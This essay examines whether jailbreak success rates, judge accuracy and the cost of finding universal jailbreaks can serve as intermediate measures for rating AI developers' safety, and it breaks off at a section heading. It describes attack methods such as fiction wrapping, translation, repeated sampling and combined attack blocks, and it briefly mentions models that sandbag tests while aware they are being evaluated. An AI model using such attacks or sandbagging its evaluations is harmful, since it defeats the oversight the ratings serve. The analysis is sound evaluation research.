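# Evaluation and red-team results as intermediate outcome measures for AI safety ratings

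## Why safety ratings need substitutes for catastrophes

A developer safety rating is an outside body's grade of how well an AI company guards against serious harm from its models. Raters publish these grades so that people who cannot inspect the companies themselves, such as customers, insurers and legislators, can compare them.

A current example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, rated nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and some came from a survey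 that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They graded on an absolute scale and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+) and Mistral last with 0.33 (an F).

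Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reported two obvious complaints from people who dislike the result. One is that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share its worries. The other came from Mistral, which objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly and leave safety controls to the customer. Both are fair criticisms of the grading. Checking the grades against what later happens would settle the matter, but nobody can do that for catastrophes.

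### Why money or law might follow a grade

The check matters more once a grade has consequences. An insurer that covers AI developers would like to charge careless companies more than careful ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers who cannot price an individual company's risk lose a critical tool against moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because someone else will pay. Premiums that ignore how careful a company is could still discourage risky activity overall, but they would do little to reward care. A trustworthy rating could let insurers reward it.

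*Operational Agency* (2026) describes a future in which insurers act as private regulators by auditing AI systems, tying premiums to particular safety practices and refusing to cover plainly unsafe designs. This has a precedent in nuclear insurance, where insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on the findings of engineering safety reports, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that downstream businesses will also have a financial reason to prefer models from audited developers if it becomes clear who bears the cost of AI failures.

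A rating would have legal standing if, for instance, a court accepted a good grade as evidence of reasonable care, or a government agency bought only from companies above some grade. In the AI Safety Index, the law informs the ratings instead. The institute showed its graders the relevant provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as a baseline for what companies are already required to do, and left the grading to their judgment.

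### Processes, intermediate outcomes and final outcomes

Evidence about a developer's safety comes in three sorts, and much confusion about ratings comes from mixing them.

A process indicator records what a developer does or promises, such as running a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find and report flaws. An intermediate outcome is a measured result of safety work, used in place of the rare harm that matters. For example, attackers might get a model to help with 4 out of 100 dangerous requests. A final outcome is the harm itself, such as deaths in a chemical attack that a model helped someone plan.

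The company would still have a bounty even if it attracted nobody or paid only for trivial finds. The figure of 4 in 100 is better evidence because the test could have gone badly. But it is still a test result and doesn't measure actual harm.

The Future of Life Institute divides its indicators differently. Under Risk Assessment, it checks whether a company offers bounties, tests for dangerous capabilities, and lets outsiders test a model before release. These are process indicators, even though the domain is meant to cover "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". A company earns credit there for running a test, but no indicator covers the result. The Current Harms domain is meant to cover "demonstrated safety outcomes", and four of its nine indicators are scores on published safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule), which are intermediate outcomes. The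 domain also includes watermarking of AI output, which is a practice, and a record of serious incidents, which comes closest to final outcomes. The single letter grade for Current Harms therefore combines all three kinds of evidence. The institute acknowledges part of the problem and advises readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

Four kinds of test result could serve as intermediate outcomes, and they need some vocabulary.

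Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor it for misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help these safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack worked. A person or program called the judge decides what counts as success in each case. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, reports this kind of measurement for four companies' models, attacked under identical conditions.

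A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattack if nothing held it back. Testers often run it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. A high score is not a sign of negligence, but it means that more harm could follow if the safeguards fail. Bug-bounty findings are the flaws that paid outsiders report, and the existence of a bounty programme does not count as a finding. The last kind of result comes from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its failures. The relevant red teams for a rating are those that work outside the developer.

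### What 25 quiet years can prove

Suppose a rater watches five developers for five years, or 25 firm-years, and sees no catastrophe. If every firm-year carries the same independent risk p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)²⁵. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher risk, a record with no catastrophes would be less than 5% likely.

There is a shortcut for this, the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley set out in 1983 and which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. For 25 firm-years that gives 3/25, or 12% a year. (The rule is meant for n above 30, but it is close enough here: the exact bound is 11.3%.)

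A 12% annual risk of catastrophe would be appalling, and five years without one cannot rule out risks much lower than that. The table shows the probability of a clean record at various true levels of risk.

| True risk per firm per year | Chance that one firm has a clean record for five years | Chance that all five firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 27.7% |
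| 12% | 52.8% | 4.1% |

A firm with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe is fifty times as dangerous as one with a 0.1% risk, yet it has a more than 75% chance of going five years without one. Pooling the records of five firms helps a little, because five years without a catastrophe at any of them is about 3.5 times as likely if each firm's annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 5%. That is some evidence, but hardly enough to set an insurance premium. Lowering the 95% upper bound on annual risk to 0.1% would take about 3,000 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five firms.

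Pooling also defeats the purpose of a rating, which is to distinguish between firms. If three firms each had a 5% annual risk of catastrophe and deserved their failing grades, there would still be a 46% chance that none of them had a catastrophe within five years. A critic could then cite their clean records as evidence against the rating. A catastrophe at one of them would strongly support the rating, but it would come too late to help the victims.

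Even this is generous, because it assumes that a firm's risk is constant. Companies replace their models several times a year, and a clean record with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Grades also change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and half a year of outcomes cannot confirm or refute a change like that.

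Surgeons have made this mistake. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate of such injuries as high as 0.4% or 12%, and the 12% matches the bound for the 25 firm-years. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare a technique the method of choice based on single studies like these.

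Tests ease the problem by supplying many more trials, since a red team can send a model hundreds of prompts in a day. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same zero-event reasoning to prompts and shows that the problem remains when the harm is rare enough. If a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because it is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Even a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts cannot double the odds in favour of the halved rate when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An intermediate outcome therefore has to happen fairly often in testing, and other evidence has to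 establish its connection with the rare harm.

### The medical precedent

Medical researchers have worked for decades on the connection between substitute measures and the outcomes they stand in for. Waiting for patients to die makes trials slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that shows up sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

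*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A valid test of the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of the hypothesis that it has no effect on the true outcome. This mainly requires two conditions. The surrogate must carry information about the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once a patient's surrogate history is known, knowing which treatment they had adds nothing to the forecast.

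Prentice uses the example of breast-cancer screening, where a diagnosis of advanced cancer could serve as a surrogate for death. For the surrogate to be valid, screening can change how many women reach an advanced diagnosis, but it must not change the risk of death among women with that diagnosis or among women without it. Otherwise the surrogate doesn't capture all of screening's effect on deaths.

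Later researchers often turn the criteria into four checks, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. The treatment's effect on the true outcome becomes statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate.

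For AI safety ratings, a developer's safeguards correspond to the treatment, attack success rate to the surrogate, and catastrophe to death. The first check requires a measured effect on the number of catastrophes, which the 25 firm-years could not provide. The last check would require that two developers with equal attack success rates face equal risk whatever else they do, even if one guards its model files so badly that a thief could take them and strip out the safeguards. No AI test passes these checks for catastrophic harm, and none is likely to soon.

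A measure can correlate with an outcome and still be a poor substitute for it. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) collects cases of this, including one involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack die more often, so doctors expected that drugs which suppress the irregular beats would save lives. The drugs did suppress them, regulators approved them for severe cases, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year in the United States took them. In a later trial that counted deaths, 63 patients taking either of two of the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo.

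Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates and stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a useful surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but useless for comparing cholesterol drugs. Medical researchers still use surrogates, but under a looser definition. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, require only some kind of scientific evidence that the surrogate can be expected to predict benefit or harm. The term "intermediate outcome" suits AI tests better because it does not imply that anyone has shown that the tests predict benefit or harm.

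### Four questions for any measure

The medical criteria turn into practical questions once firms take the place of treatments.

A measure used for safety ratings must be comparable across firms. Prentice's condition requires the surrogate to have the same relation to the true outcome under every treatment being compared. For a rating, an attack success rate of 4% has to mean the same thing at every company. It will not if the testers used different requests, judges or threat models. A threat model specifies who attacks, for what purpose, with what resources, and what counts as success, so a test that assumes a bored teenager is not comparable to one that assumes a funded laboratory.

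AI test results depend more on the tester than blood-pressure readings do. Kaur notes that a harm rate describes the whole test as well as the model. The rate can change when testers sample different prompts, assume a different attacker, score the answers by another rule or put more work into elicitation, even if the model stays the same. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through tools, prompts, computing time or further training. Results also depend on the number of attempts. For example, pass@k, a common score, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it can rise but not fall as k grows. A low score may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the testers made too little effort.

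The medical comparison is limited because, unlike a tumour, a developer whose premium depends on a score has an incentive to improve it, and may be able to do so without reducing the risk. Either the company or the model itself can sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging is easier for a model that has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested.

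It is also unclear whether test scores predict harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that refusal rates and similar measures are often treated as real-world results, although halving a toxicity score need not halve any actual harm. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why Prentice's condition is hard even to check for ordinary AI products: the test scores a model's outputs, the outcome concerns users' behaviour, and there is no common unit on which to observe both. Schultzberg instead proposes checking whether changes in the test score predicted changes in the outcome across many past changes to a product. Across 183 interventions from the archive of the media site Upworthy, the relationship was weak, even though both the test score and the outcome were measured precisely.

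Raters cannot collect such pairs for catastrophes. They can look for them among more common harms, such as fraud or computer break-ins, but must then argue that whatever links the test to those harms also links it to catastrophes. Prentice thought that data on the true outcome would usually need support from biological or mechanistic reasoning. For catastrophic AI risk, raters must rely almost entirely on reasoning about mechanisms.

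## Jailbreak success rates and when they can be compared

Almost every paper on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Raters can compare few of these rates across companies, because a change in the testing procedure can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

### From requests to a percentage

The testers begin with a set of harmful requests, for example 100 questions about fraud, malware and weapons. An attack alters each request, perhaps by wrapping it in a story or translating it into another language, or it alters the settings that control how the model generates text. The model then answers once or many times, and a judge labels each response a success or a failure. Finally, the testers need a rule for turning several labels into one verdict per request. The usual rule counts a request as a success if any of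 its responses succeeded. With K attempts allowed per request:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all requests)

The attack success rate counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works, so it can be far higher than the share of attempts that work. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 requests, and get exactly one success on 80 requests and none on the other 20, the attack success rate is 80%, but only 80 of the 5,000 attempts (1.6%) worked.

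### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, asked when two jailbreak success rates can support the claim that one system is safer than another. They started with an analogy to clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old drug survive for three years, doctors care about those figures as estimates of how future patients will fare. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on the other would not make sense, however large the trial.

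An attack success rate is also an estimate, and a threat model specifies what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version with three parts:

- **Success criteria** settle exactly which responses count as undesirable, as an infallible expert would decide.
- **A goal distribution** covers the harmful requests that matter and how likely each one is.
- **Conditions** cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

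Together with the rule for adding up attempts, these define a true attack success probability, written α. Two measured rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two values of α. Comparing three-year survival with two-year survival, for example, would fail this condition. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate accurately estimates its own α. This requires requests that represent the goal distribution and a judge that applies the success criteria correctly.

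A bigger test fixes neither problem, since it only measures the wrong thing more precisely. A precise definition of undesirable behaviour isn't enough either. Testers could define it as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

### Counting attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows how this chance grows with K when p is 0.01.

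| Attempts (K) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

The 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. In 2023 Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's generation settings. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, while a well-known rival attack that appends an optimised string of characters succeeded on 31%. But the new attack drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while the rival got one response per request. Comparing the two rates is the same mistake as comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries too, using strings it had already produced while searching for its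 final one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses to every request under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

The two rates can diverge like this because an average doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. Suppose the single-attempt rate is 20%. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If every request succeeds one time in five, the best-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. More random settings moved the models from the first pattern towards the second. A rater therefore can't convert one company's single-attempt rate to match another company's 50-attempt rate unless the testers kept the results for each request.

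Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts per request. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and most scored below 0.6, while the plain requests, tried once each, scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a high temperature (which makes its word choices more random), and got 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable either, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the extra attempts.

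The success rate on a single attempt estimates how often someone who asks once and gives up would succeed, while the rate over K attempts does the same for someone who keeps asking. A rating concerned with catastrophic misuse should give more weight to the persistent attacker. K has to be the same for every company, and a curve of success rate against number of attempts would be better than the rate at any single K.

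### Harmful requests that are not harmful

The 0.31 for plain requests should already have raised suspicion, because Llama 2 7B was one of the safest models in Chu and colleagues' study. Another model complied with 52% of the same requests without any attack. In categories such as adult content and disclosure of AI use, compliance with plain requests reached 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many break no plausible policy. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's usage policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of these ask whether the model *can* do something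 forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular demographic groups, but give no details of any campaign, so a model could answer yes and ask for more information without having written any forbidden material. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition".

If a test includes such requests, a rater using it would score a company whose model sensibly answers questions about dating apps below one whose model refuses them.

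Even established request sets differ in difficulty. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied the same nine families of attack to requests from two such sets, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. The same model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on the first set and 42.8% on the second. Adjusting for the mix of topics cut the difference from 15.3 percentage points to 11.4, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. Claims that a model is weaker on one type of harm than on another need similar caution, because unless someone has calibrated the requests, those for one type may be a harder test than those for the other.

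### Judges that make mistakes

Researchers don't agree on what a judge should look for. *JailMeter* (2026) lists the criteria in common use: whether a response violates OpenAI's policy, how toxic it is, and how harmful it is. These criteria can give very different results, because a response can be abusive without answering the request, or polite while giving dangerous instructions.

Even with an agreed definition, a judge makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the rate that testers should expect to measure is:

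E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of responses correctly for each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that it undercounts successes on the first system and overcounts them on the second.

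Changing the judge has reversed the order of two real models' attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Error rates vary greatly between judges. Gao compared several with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were not successes. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of real successes. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same 900 responses from one small model and got compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest judges caused most of that spread because they tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when they were presented as fiction or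 history. Among the other five judges, the highest rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on which of four sets of responses they judged.

The usual check on a judge, how often it agrees with a reference judge, can miss failures this bad. One of Bin Safi's small judges found no compliance in 900 responses from a second model, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time, because most of the responses were refusals and it recognised most of those. The reference judge found compliance in 14.2% of the responses, and human readers of a sample put the compliance rate at about 28%.

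*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst judge performance. It compared four judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found them close to random guessing. However, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the result applies to contested cases and not to a whole test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better performance on two other sets of human labels. The best of six common judging methods, which splits each request into parts and scores them separately, was right 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The method's own developers built the first set, but it also performed best on the second. Good judges therefore exist, and the poor results mostly show that a rater cannot assume a published success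 rate came from one.

Allowing many attempts per request can inflate the success rate even with a good judge, because every extra response is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes and its errors are independent, 39.5% of requests will be counted as successful jailbreaks after 50 attempts each, even if no response truly succeeded. Errors on the same request probably tend to repeat, which would lower that figure, but the best judge in Mu's comparison had a false positive rate of 4% to 6%.

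*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in practice. The Best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest measured success rate of the attacks compared on one small model. After the researchers corrected each rate for the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful, it had the lowest.

### One attack that scored 96.0% and 2.7%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) varied the judge and the number of attempts within one study. It tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The crudest of its three judges, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier. The third is a larger Qwen3 model that uses the published StrongREJECT rubric to check for refusal and then score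 how specific and convincing the answer is.

One attack translates requests into languages that are scarce in training data and translates the answers back into English. Keyword matching scored it a success in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier in 94 (62.7%) and the rubric judge in 4 (2.7%). It was the most effective of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least effective according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Such a response gives no help, but it contains no refusal phrase for keyword matching to detect.

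The rubric judge was not always stricter. An attack that hides the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier on all three models, and 37.3% with the rubric judge. No single conversion factor could make the three judges' figures comparable.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% and the fiction attack scored 32%, but the rewording attack had five searches of up to five rounds each and the fiction attack had one try. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the rewording attack to a single search of five rounds and gave the fiction attack five tries, the rewording attack scored 16% and the fiction attack 66%. This also changed the structure of the search, so the number of attempts alone may not explain the whole difference.

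These reversals concern attacks, and a rating compares models. Averaging the published results over the eight attacks for each model gives a more reassuring picture:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Rubric judge | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between the scores varied much more. Qwen3 looks barely worse than Llama 2 according to the classifier and more than twice as bad according to the rubric judge. An insurer could have used any of the judges to find the weakest model, but premiums set in proportion to the scores would have depended on which judge it used. This is one study of three models whose safeguards differ widely, and companies with similar safeguards would be easier to rank in the wrong order.

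Nguyen and colleagues also repeated plain requests. On a single attempt, all three judges scored Llama 2-7B as complying with none of the 50. After 100 attempts per request at an ordinary temperature, keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the rubric judge for 50%. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

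Chouldechova and colleagues got a score of 0.83 by repeating plain requests, but the true rate of harmful help was probably well below that. They used the classifier from Huang and colleagues' work, which gave 80% here where the stricter judge gave 50%. They also used the 160 requests they had criticised. Their figure is still good evidence that repetition raises the score.

### What small models can show about frontier systems

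The open models in these studies are small, and several are years old. Researchers choose them because they can control every setting and repeat the test later, and because companies sometimes suspend accounts used to submit harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues state that their results cannot establish what would happen with deployed systems.

The experiments show that the choice of judge or the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. The formulas behind these reversals don't depend on model size, so anyone who compares frontier systems has to show that their ranking hasn't been reversed in the same way. The sizes of the effects don't carry over from small models to frontier systems. A frontier system may have filters and monitors around the model, and repeated attempts help little against a filter that blocks a request the same way every time. Its responses may also be easier or harder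 to judge than those of a small model that lapses into gibberish.

The better a company's safeguards, the more a judge's false alarms distort the measured success rate. Take a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 4% of failures, about as good as the best in Mu's study. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time against one company and 0.1% against another, the measured rates will be about 4.9% and 4.1%. The tenfold difference almost disappears because most of the flagged responses are false alarms. People can remove most of these by reading every flagged response. In a test of 1,000 single attempts, that would be about 49 responses for the first company and 41 for the second, which is a day's work. This would not recover the successes that the judge missed.

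### Does a standard test solve the problem?

An obvious reply to all this is that everyone should use the same requests, attacks, judge and counting rule. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of a project to benchmark the speed of AI hardware and software, released a draft of such a test in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, set out the method. The testers put 1,200 plain requests in 12 categories of harm to a model, and a judge marks each response as violating or not. The testers then rewrite every request using each of a fixed set of attack tactics, and the same judge marks the new responses. The headline result is the difference:

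Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

Across 39 models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and 35 models dropped at least one grade level. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promises "a strict, apples-to-apples comparison".

The test largely meets the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. Every model faces the same requests and tactics, so the test never compares the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt. The choice of tactics is still a problem, because the score weights them all equally and weak tactics dilute strong ones. All but one tactic cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but models varied widely in which tactics hurt them. A different mix of tactics could therefore rank the models differently, and Goel and colleagues say that the tactics need to represent how people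 actually attack these systems.

The test falls short on measurement validity. In a check on 921 items, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses and missed 17.1% of violating ones. Goel and colleagues chose it as the best of five candidates. One rejected candidate missed 84.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless responses, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. If the true violation rate were 20%, the judge-error formula gives a measured rate of about 4% for the first rejected judge and about 78% for the second.

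The judge's errors don't cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, even though the same judge marks both halves of the test. If its error rates are the same in both halves, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.829 − 0.297, or about 0.53, so the measured gap would be about half the true one.

The published numbers are also inconsistent with the judge having the same error rates on attacks and plain requests. Under attack, the judge marked 39.9% of responses as violating, and solving the formula for α gives a true rate of about 19%. On plain requests it marked 20.1% as violating, which gives an impossible true rate of −18%. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless responses should mark at least that share of all responses as violating, even if none of them are. If the figures from the check are roughly right, the judge must wrongly flag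 a smaller share of harmless responses to plain requests than to attacks.

Some of the Resilience Gap therefore comes from the judge rather than the models, and we can't tell how much from the published error rates. If the judge's false positive rate on plain requests was about 5% and it missed the same share of violations as before, a true violation rate of 19% in both halves would produce the whole published gap, even though the attacks had no effect. That is very unlikely, since jailbreaks clearly work on some models. The 921 items may also differ from the responses of the 39 models. But a test meant to isolate the effect of attacks should be able to rule out the possibility that they had none.

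The same weakness affects comparisons between companies. A shared judge can produce more false alarms on one company's models than on another's, perhaps because one gives curt refusals and the other gives long, careful answers that leave out anything dangerous. Bin Safi encountered this problem with responses that turn a harmful request into its opposite. For example, a model that gets a question about stealing card data may reply with advice on keeping the data safe. Classing such responses as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that comparisons can mislead even when testers standardise the whole set-up.

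In its FAQ for the draft, MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which would include setting insurance premiums. The draft tests only single exchanges in English. It covers only open-weight models and reports their results anonymously, so nobody can use it to compare companies by name. MLCommons planned to release a full version in early 2026 with a more accurate judge and public leaderboards.

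A standard test would be far more useful if testers checked the judge separately for each company, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Measuring a false positive rate of about 4% to within two percentage points takes only about 370 harmless responses labelled by people. They could then correct each company's jailbreak rate using the judge's error rates for that company. They would still have to choose how many attempts to allow. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoids that choice by estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

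## The time and money it takes to break a model's safeguards

Some testers measure how many hours an expert needs, or how much an automated search costs, to find a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one such method, and the success rate of an average attack is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. For the best-defended models, that rate is also so close to zero that attacks wrongly judged successful can outnumber the real successes.

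A pass-or-fail test would not separate the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its expert took ten minutes to find one in one system and more than seven hours in another.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. In June and July 2026, its staff attacked the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

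The testers began with 67 building blocks of known attacks. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and the testers usually rewrote them, because companies patch attacks that circulate word for word. Twenty-three of the blocks are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. The other 44 add something to a core strategy, such as a persona, a disguise for the text or a follow-up message. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same blocks.

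The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside specialists reviewed each one. The other half openly state a harmful aim. Choosing requests this way mostly avoids the problem of including ones that break no plausible policy. The specialists disagreed somewhat about the chemical and explosives requests, but the models refused almost all of those when the testers sent them without a jailbreak.

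Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would take more than two million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that model and domain unless it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again dropped any that worked on fewer than half. They then tried the rest on all 72 requests in the domain and counted any that worked on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

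| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, so an equally skilled attacker would hardly need to search for one. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that cheap random attacks might be useful for rating models, although the result covers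 only two models, both with weak safeguards.

Biology was the only domain where no attack was universal on any of the four flagships. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical paper doesn't support that, because the $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

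### Two ways to count the cost

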